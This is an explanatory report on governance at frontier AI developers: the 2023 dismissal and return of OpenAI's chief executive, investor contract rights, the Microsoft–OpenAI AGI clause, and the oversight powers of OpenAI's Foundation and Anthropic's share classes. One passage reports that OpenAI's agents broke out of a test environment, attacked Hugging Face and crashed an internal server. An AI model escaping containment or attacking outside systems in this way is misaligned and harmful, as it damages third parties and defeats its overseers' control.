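On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed the dismissal and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, as Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They told Murati that night. On Friday she called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

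The directors posted the announcement online at once. They wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned within hours, as did head of research Jakub Pachocki and a few other researchers.

Over the weekend the directors discussed Altman's return with him while both sides prepared alternatives. Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. The directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of both companies. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy with the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks soon ended over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

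On Sunday Altman returned to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. His text messages with Murati indicate that she had used her position as interim chief executive to rehire him. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, and said it stood by its decision to fire Altman. Nadella then announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them.

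By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The letter, quoted in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, called for the board to bring back Altman and Brockman, and to appoint two new independent directors before all the current directors resigned.

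Investors also pressed the board. Thrive led an effort to bring Altman back, other funds looked into suing, and one venture firm reportedly helped draft the employees' letter, according to Fortune (2023). The three directors who had not changed sides were still willing to wait and see how many employees would actually quit.

They reached an agreement on Tuesday night. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director. D'Angelo kept his seat, and the other two seats went to Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The new board would oversee an independent review of what had happened.

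Altman had discussed possible directors with Microsoft's executives by text message that day. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports that Nadella objected to two of them because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussion. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer's seat on the board.

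### What had Altman done?

Sutskever made the fullest written case against Altman in a 52-page memo to the three independent directors, who had asked him for evidence. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He testified that he thought dismissing Altman was the right response.

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. For example, he wrote that Altman had lied to her about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about a safety board's role in approving a new model, but he never asked Kwon about it. In his deposition, Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

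That is a serious flaw in the memo, but it doesn't make the accusation false. Murati testified for the 2026 trial that she had asked Kwon herself and that his account did not match Altman's. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* quotes her broader complaint that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite". She also said her concerns were entirely about management, and she had wanted Altman to lead more clearly.

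Toner testified that the board dismissed Altman over a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to its oversight, rather than any single act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). She and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from screenshots on Twitter. Altman answered that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he accepted that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release. The two sides agree on most of these facts but disagree about whether this behavior amounts to hiding things from the board.

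Altman told the jury there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Microsoft's executives saw the dispute as personal. Two days after the dismissal, Scott told colleagues in an email that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*), and Nadella later suggested jealousy as a motive. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake in ending the crisis, but its executives' explanation has some basis. One of the memo's complaints was that Altman had told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever could have had both a personal grievance and a valid complaint about the same conduct.

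The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that:

- a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman had led to the dismissal;
- the board's public statement had given its reasons accurately;
- concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances were not the cause;
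- the board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The last finding is weaker than it sounds, because a board may replace a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct does not require it. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI released only a summary. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence. Toner and McCauley said in response to the review that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", as quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

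The review contradicts a popular theory that the directors had tried to stop a dangerous project. Safety, as in the dispute over Kwon's opinion, was one of several subjects on which the directors and executives felt they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. Neither the review nor the testimony establishes whether he meant to mislead anyone.

### Dismissing a chief executive and keeping the company running

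The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and they still had it on Monday night. After Sutskever changed sides, three of the four remaining directors supported the decision, which was a majority. But very few people at OpenAI were willing to work for the chief executive the board had chosen.

OpenAI needed researchers, computers and money, and the board could not order anyone to supply them. The researchers could resign and work for a competitor, since California doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid this. Microsoft provided the computers. The investors who might have paid for a smaller OpenAI wanted Altman back. Unlike Travis Kalanick at Uber in 2017, Altman never lost the support of the investors his company depended on for money.

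According to Sutskever, executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replied that this would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. Her reply infuriated the staff, who quoted it in their letter. But it is a reasonable position for a charity, because a nonprofit's directors have to serve its purpose, and they might decide that closing a laboratory serves humanity better than letting someone they distrust run it.

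Microsoft's offer weakened that argument. If the staff moved together, they would continue the same research under Altman at an ordinary company, where the nonprofit would have no authority over them. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" of how best to pursue the mission, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. By settling, the directors kept the nonprofit in control of OpenAI, kept D'Angelo on the board and obtained a review. But they reversed Altman's dismissal, which made any later threat to use the same power much less credible.

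### Could better preparation have saved the decision?

The board prepared poorly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. His memo had suggested people the directors could talk to, but he could not recall any discussion of contacting them. WilmerHale found that the board had not conducted a full inquiry, had not given Altman a chance to respond and had not expected the firing to destabilise the company. Sutskever had assumed that employees would not "feel strongly either way".

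The directors had reasons for secrecy. Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The directors also risked losing their majority. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and Sutskever testified that he and Altman had discussed removing her and that he had at one point supported it. If an Altman ally had taken her seat, the board could have split three to three.

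The directors no longer needed secrecy once Altman knew he was fired, but they still didn't explain their decision in detail. They could have published examples, met the staff and shown them evidence, and briefed Microsoft properly. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella testified he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement, and that he called the board's handling of the firing "amateur city". Without reasons, employees had to choose between a leader they knew and directors most of them rarely saw.

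The board may not have said more partly because much of the evidence came from Murati, who did not want to defend the decision. Toner testified that Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" the dismissal. The directors thought she was the person who could do that, by telling her colleagues that her own complaints had contributed to the decision. Toner said Murati held back until she knew which way the wind was blowing, and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

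The board's most damaging avoidable mistake was probably voting before it had a successor who agreed with the decision and would explain it to the staff. If Murati was unwilling, the directors could have looked for someone else or waited. But an outsider would have had less influence over the researchers, as Shear's brief appointment showed, and waiting would have risked a leak or the loss of the majority for firing Altman.

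### The employees' money and Microsoft's offer

Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. After the dismissal, the sale was in doubt, as Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the deal to happen, or expected a lower price, according to The Information. The sale resumed after Altman returned.

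The buyers planned to spend up to $1 billion, and possibly more, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. If they had spent $1 billion and bought only from the 770 current employees, those employees would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. The actual average was probably lower because former employees and investors could also sell, and individual amounts would have varied widely.

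Microsoft's offer reduced the risk of leaving. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing the team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity. That is more than $32 million per employee and nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he acknowledged a figure of up to $29 billion at the trial. For an employee who expected Microsoft to honour such terms, staying at an OpenAI that most colleagues had left could have been much riskier than joining Altman at Microsoft.

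Money and Microsoft's offer can't explain how the revolt began. Pachocki and others resigned on Friday, two days before Nadella made the offer public, and Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman they would quit. Some of them presumably acted out of loyalty, anger at the lack of explanation or fear for their work. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own equity and that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. Because nearly everyone signed, it is impossible to tell how many people would have done so for each motive alone.

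We also can't tell from the signature count how many employees would have left. They wrote that they "may choose to resign", and signing carried little risk once most of their colleagues had signed. After his return, Altman told staff in a message that OpenAI had not lost a single employee (Altman and Taylor, *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*). A substantial minority might have stayed if the directors had held out for another week, but the directors would have risked the company by relying on that.

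The directors could have reduced this pressure by waiting until after the share sale, which was due to close the following month. But the extra cash might have made it easier for employees to leave, and the value of their remaining shares would still have depended on investors' confidence in OpenAI. Because the nonprofit had decided to pay staff in equity, any dismissal that frightened investors would cost the staff money.

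The directors could do even less about Microsoft. More notice and clearer reasons might have made Nadella less hostile, but he would still have had to protect Microsoft's investment. He testified that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been losing them to a competitor. People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown* reports that he denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, but that McCauley had testified that Nadella seemed interested in restoring the previous leadership. Either way, his offer to hire the staff gave them a credible way to leave together.

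Other employers would also have hired OpenAI's staff. Salesforce's chief executive publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, and Khosla was willing to fund a new company led by Altman. But a start-up would have needed time to obtain computers and customers, and a scattered team would have lost much of its value. Microsoft already had the computers, the customers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. A more skilful board might have kept Murati's support, persuaded more of the staff and survived some resignations, but it could not have made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft over a weekend. The nonprofit had accepted that dependence since Microsoft's first investment in 2019, in return for the money and computers it needed.

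## What control do investors get in private AI developers?

Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in November 2023, but the computing power it supplied and its offer to hire the staff helped bring Sam Altman back as chief executive. Investors in a private company seldom rely on votes alone. They negotiate a contract before they invest, and it can give them powers that buyers of listed shares do not get.

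### The ordinary venture contract

Venture funds usually buy convertible preferred shares. If the company is sold or closes, the fund can either take its money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything or convert its shares into ordinary ones. Suppose a fund pays $100 million for 20% of a start-up. Converting earns the fund more if the company later sells for over $500 million. At a price of $300 million, the fund would take back its $100 million, since 20% would be only $60 million. At $1 billion, it would convert and receive $200 million.

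This protects the fund's money but gives it no say in how the company spends it. Funds negotiate further rights to get that say, and Aran and Pollman describe most of these rights.

| Right | What an investor can do with it | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | Vote on budgets, plans and the choice of chief executive | Win if the other directors disagree |
| Board observer | Attend meetings, read the papers and argue | Vote |
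| Veto over listed decisions | Block new debt, dividends, a closure, a larger board or a change to the charter | Block anything that isn't on the list |
| Information rights | See accounts and budgets, and notice trouble early | Stop anything |
| Money in stages | Withhold the next payment if the company misses a target | Recover what the company has already spent |

Most of the control rights that investors get in private AI developers are vetoes. An investor with a veto over debt can stop a developer from borrowing $5 billion for a data centre, but can't use it to make the developer spend $5 million on testing a model for dangerous abilities. The parties could add model releases to the list of decisions that need investor consent, but the usual list covers money and the share structure.

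A new class of preferred shares normally requires a change to the charter, so investors who can block such changes can bargain each time the company raises money. They rarely have to use the veto. Aran and Pollman note that most start-up boards decide unanimously, because the directors already know who could block which decisions.

### What Microsoft got instead of votes

The fullest public account of Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI comes from Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority. According to its *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had only the voting rights that typically protect a financial investor. The 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement removed that right. Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat on the board in July 2024,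 after about seven months.

The cap on Microsoft's profits was a multiple of its investment, and the nonprofit would receive everything above it. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, cites press reports that the cap was $92 billion, roughly seven times Microsoft's investment. Once an investor reaches such a cap, it no longer has a reason to push for more profit. Below the cap, Microsoft gained from faster growth as any other shareholder would.

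Instead of votes, Microsoft got an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, although OpenAI could still use and sell its own work. OpenAI also had to run its models on Microsoft's cloud and buy the supercomputers Microsoft built for it. The CMA found that OpenAI still decided which models to develop. But until January 2025, OpenAI needed a waiver from Microsoft to get computing power anywhere else, which gave Microsoft more direct influence over the pace of OpenAI's research than an ordinary venture fund's vetoes would have.

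### Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI?

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology had one exception that gave OpenAI power over Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI) once OpenAI achieved it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the exception to a 2019 announcement in which OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Until October 2025, only OpenAI's board could declare that the company had achieved AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Directors who feared what Microsoft might do with a very powerful system could, in theory, have declared it AGI to keep it from Microsoft.

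The 2023 agreement made that much harder, if press reports about it are right. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it can do. According to a report by The Information, which Willison cites, the agreement instead required systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. A model could then outperform most professionals and still not count as AGI because it couldn't earn enough. The exception would also have cost those investors little, since it could apply only once OpenAI was able to pay them in full.

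OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI was declared, and would include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Those research rights would expire in 2030 even without verification.

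OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that its revenue payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer has any effect. On the published terms, OpenAI's directors can no longer withhold a model from Microsoft by declaring AGI, and Microsoft can no longer stop OpenAI from selling that model through other cloud companies.

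### Money that depended on restructuring

OpenAI's later investors wanted the profit cap removed, and they made their funding subject to deadlines. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. The CMA records that the outside investors received convertible interests. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had two years to become a for-profit business, or the investment would turn into debt. That debt would have been nearly twice OpenAI's 2024 revenue of about $3.5 billion.

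SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set a tighter deadline. In spring 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, and disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The nonprofit's directors had the authority to reject the restructuring or delay it for another year, but the company would then have had to find up to $20 billion elsewhere. SoftBank could therefore influence their decision without a seat on the board.

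OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, reports that their October 2025 deal allowed OpenAI to complete the restructuring about two months before SoftBank's deadline. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI on its own or with other partners. In return, it gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts.

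The deadlines left parts of the new structure open. In December 2024, OpenAI's board proposed a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold a significant stake. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the company. SoftBank still invested, apparently caring more about getting ordinary shares with no limit on profits than about who chose the directors.

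Ordinary shares also allow OpenAI to list on a stock exchange. It filed confidential papers for a listing in June 2026, but said it had not decided on timing, partly because some of its plans are "likely easier as a private company" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

### Amazon and Google as Anthropic's suppliers

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but neither can vote on who sits on its board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4% after the November 2026 listing. Both companies negotiated most of their terms while Anthropic was still private. Google also agreed by contract to limit its stake to 15%, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune.

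Amazon's influence over Anthropic comes from selling it computing power and from the conditions attached to its investment. Amazon invested $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which cites Amazon's accounts, Amazon has also offered a credit facility that lets Anthropic borrow more, in steps, as Amazon delivers computing capacity. The investor therefore has to reach the milestones, whereas in an ordinary venture deal the start-up does.

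Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, with $10 billion paid immediately and the rest dependent on milestones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie the remaining $30 billion to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in its public filing. If Anthropic held back a model for six months of safety testing and missed one of these targets, it could lose access to billions of dollars even if nobody at Google had objected to the tests.

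The chip company Broadcom is a supplier and lender to Anthropic and, since the listing, a shareholder. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes as payment for equipment that it leases to Anthropic. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the contract. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would add $400 million a year in interest. A supplier can therefore make a breach expensive for Anthropic without any say in its management.

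Anthropic is in a stronger position than OpenAI was in 2023, because it buys from several competing suppliers and has just raised a lot of cash. Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private share sale alongside it. Google bought about $10 billion of those shares. This replaced half of the $20 billion Anthropic could still have requested under Google's conditional commitment, so Anthropic no longer has to meet any conditions to get that half.

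But Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. About $70.7 billion of this was due in the 12 months after September 2026. The new cash covers that year but only about 13% of the total, so Anthropic will have to increase its revenue quickly or raise more from investors. These commitments may do more to discourage a long pause in development than any right its shareholders hold.

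### What American and British regulators concluded

The FTC's staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google, using internal documents that the companies had to hand over. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained consultation rights, some control rights and some exclusivity, though these varied from deal to deal. The partnerships also gave the cloud companies confidential information about the developers' models, finances and customers, which they could use to build competing products. In some of the documents, the companies considered that a cloud company might eventually buy its partner outright.

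The developers also had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's own cloud services, which the staff call circular spending. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion, and the developer must spend $4 billion of it on that company's services. If those services cost $2.5 billion to provide, the investor has paid only $3.5 billion for a stake priced at $5 billion. The developer has built its systems around one supplier, so leaving would be expensive.

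The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get chips and skilled engineers. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Their report combines or anonymises much of the evidence, so readers often can't tell which company had which rights.

In December 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI during the dispute over Altman. British merger law distinguishes "material influence", such as the ability to veto a company's plans, from control, which is the ability to determine them. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence but not control. It gave particular weight to OpenAI's recent steps to get computing power elsewhere. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, so the CMA found no change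 that it had the power to review.

During the investigation, OpenAI first told the regulator that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. It later described Microsoft's position in five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these "potential levers". OpenAI was renegotiating its contracts with Microsoft at the time, so it had a reason to stress its dependence. The published decision blacks out what the inputs were and most of what OpenAI said about them. The blacked-out passages might contain the best evidence of how an investor without votes puts pressure on a frontier developer.

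In 2024 the British regulator also declined to pursue the Anthropic partnerships. It found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and that it had no power to review Amazon's deal because the companies' British business was too small. Both decisions came before the much larger commitments of 2026. Merger reviews concern competition, so none of these decisions addresses whether an investor could make a developer more or less careful.

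### Developers where the founder keeps control

Mira Murati, a participant in the OpenAI crisis, has since founded her own developer, Thinking Machines Lab. The Information reported in 2025 that her vote on its board equals the number of directors plus one. On a board of five, she would have six votes and the other four directors one each. Delaware law allows a charter to give one director more votes than another. Super-voting shares let a founder replace directors who disobey, but under the reported terms Murati could outvote the other directors without replacing them, so they could not dismiss her as OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman.

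Investors led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz still put about $2 billion into the company in July 2025, before it had released a product. Murati's votes gave her no power to keep colleagues from leaving, and in January 2026 two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI.

Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company said it would sell nothing before it had built a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. According to press reports, it had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. It hasn't published its voting terms, so outsiders can't tell whether its protection from commercial pressure is written into a contract or depends on investors' patience. CNBC reported in 2025 that Meta had tried to buy the company. Sutskever refused to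 sell, and no investor is publicly known to have tried to overrule him.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek grew without venture capital. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he co-founded. Press accounts based on Chinese company records put his stake in DeepSeek at about 84% in early 2025. He told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but that American restrictions on advanced chips were. A founder in this position doesn't have to satisfy investors but must still deal with the government. In March 2025, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely because the authorities worried about leaks.

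### Have investors slowed, steered or sped up development?

Investors have sped up development most obviously by paying for it. When OpenAI took Microsoft's first $1 billion in 2019, it said that building a product to cover its costs "would mean changing our focus", and that licensing its technology would avoid this. Within a few years, it was selling ChatGPT to the public and had investors whose returns depended on its sales. OpenAI needed ever more computing power and had to pay for it, so Microsoft did not have to order that change.

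Microsoft clearly influenced where OpenAI's models ran and who could sell them. It may also have slowed OpenAI's research, since OpenAI wanted more computing power than the companies' original arrangement provided, but any slowdown would have been a side effect of the commercial deal rather than a safety measure.

There is no well-documented case of an investor using its contractual rights to delay a frontier model on safety grounds. The closest known case involves Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI. The two companies had set up a joint safety board to review new models before release. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

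Investors may have urged caution in private, and the most informative parts of these contracts remain secret. Zinner points out that suppliers may have rights at Anthropic without ever having used them to apply pressure. But to make a developer slow down, an investor would have to threaten to withhold something the developer couldn't easily get elsewhere, and leading developers now have many alternatives. According to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and supply it with computing power. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but never went to court, and in April 2026 it gave up its exclusive rights.

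## Who can overrule the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic now?

Investors have seldom made a frontier developer more careful, but OpenAI and Anthropic each have a separate body whose job is to protect a public mission. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints OpenAI's whole board. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, chooses most of the directors. Either body could in principle appoint directors who would overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

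### What OpenAI promised two states

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI dropped that part after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). They had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Critics petitioned Bonta to go further. OpenAI (2025) replied in a May letter to him that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations.

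That October, both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan. OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, and the Foundation received about 26% of it. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put the stake's value at $130 billion. The Foundation controls the company through special Class N shares, so it could in principle sell the whole 26% and still choose the board.

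The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main terms:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new stock that could vote on directors.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.
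- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights.

The mission-only rule is stricter than the ordinary law for public benefit corporations. If a model would earn $10 billion but make cyberattacks easier, Anthropic's directors, like those of any ordinary public benefit corporation, could weigh the money against the danger, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the money.

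California is entitled to notice of changes but cannot veto them. If Bonta disliked a change, he would have to either persuade the Foundation to drop it or go to court. The memorandum can help his office learn of problems early, because senior managers must be available to meet with the office every quarter.

### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's listing plans

Musk, who had donated tens of millions of dollars to OpenAI, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. In March 2025, the judge refused to block the conversion while the case went on, and she dismissed his claims after the 2026 trial. The new structure therefore stands, and the two attorneys general are the main outsiders who can hold the Foundation to its promises.

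OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, which could test those promises. Selling shares to the public would not in itself end the Foundation's control, but the Foundation could agree to changes that investors wanted. Its directors would have to decide whether those changes served the mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by the advocacy groups Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and its safety committee's powers would survive a listing.

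### If OpenAI's chief executive refused to stop a release

Suppose Altman wants OpenAI to release a model that would bring in billions of dollars, even though the safety committee believes it would help criminals break into hospital networks.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, or someone designated to act instead, makes the first decision on whether the model is safe enough to release.

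The committee can then vote to halt the release. It doesn't need Altman's consent or a vote of the company's board, because the memorandum requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. If Altman released the model anyway, the company would breach that contract. The Foundation could ask a court to enforce it, and California could sue over the memorandum. But the full board of the Foundation would probably have to authorise the Foundation's lawsuit, and a company can release a model much faster than a court can hold a hearing. After the release, a judge could still order OpenAI to withdraw the model if it runs on OpenAI's own servers.

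The company's board could settle the matter sooner by ordering Altman to comply or dismissing him. If a majority of its directors backed him, the Foundation's board could replace them.

This last step is the most likely to stall, because almost everyone on the Foundation's board also sits on the company's board, including Altman. Directors who had just supported him at the company would have to vote at the Foundation to remove themselves. Only two Foundation directors are known to have no seat on the company's board: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

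Delaware required that, within a year of the conversion, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, not sit on the company's board. Christiano's appointment met that condition. California's memorandum calls for a "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which might have meant someone who was already a director in 2025. Either way, two directors cannot outvote the rest of the Foundation's board.

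### How OpenAI's safety committee has used its power

The committee has delayed releases. Kolter testified at Musk's trial that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had resisted. His testimony is the best evidence that the arrangement works, although Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The testimony is also little help in predicting what would happen if Altman refused.

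An incident in July 2026 raised doubts about how much the committee hears. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible for the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16.

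All this happened before anyone had to decide whether to release the models. The committee could still have intervened, because its authority covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation.

Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them supervise the company. The Foundation could fix this, because the memorandum requires the company to supply, free of charge, the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides.

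The Foundation's leaders may not see supervising the company as its main job. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation doesn't have to do itself. But he didn't mention the Foundation's power to overrule the company, which matters most when the company gets a safety decision wrong.

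Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The Foundation's wealth also depends on the company's success. If a release added $20 billion to OpenAI's value, a 26% stake would gain $5.2 billion. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the final settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did. But she said that for directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

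### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic was never a charity, so it did not have to negotiate its structure with an attorney general. Its leaders proposed special voting rights for the founders. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that they asked shareholders to approve these rights before the listing. In November 2026, Anthropic priced its offering of 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026).

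The public can buy only Class A shares. The table follows Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before pricing.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
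| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

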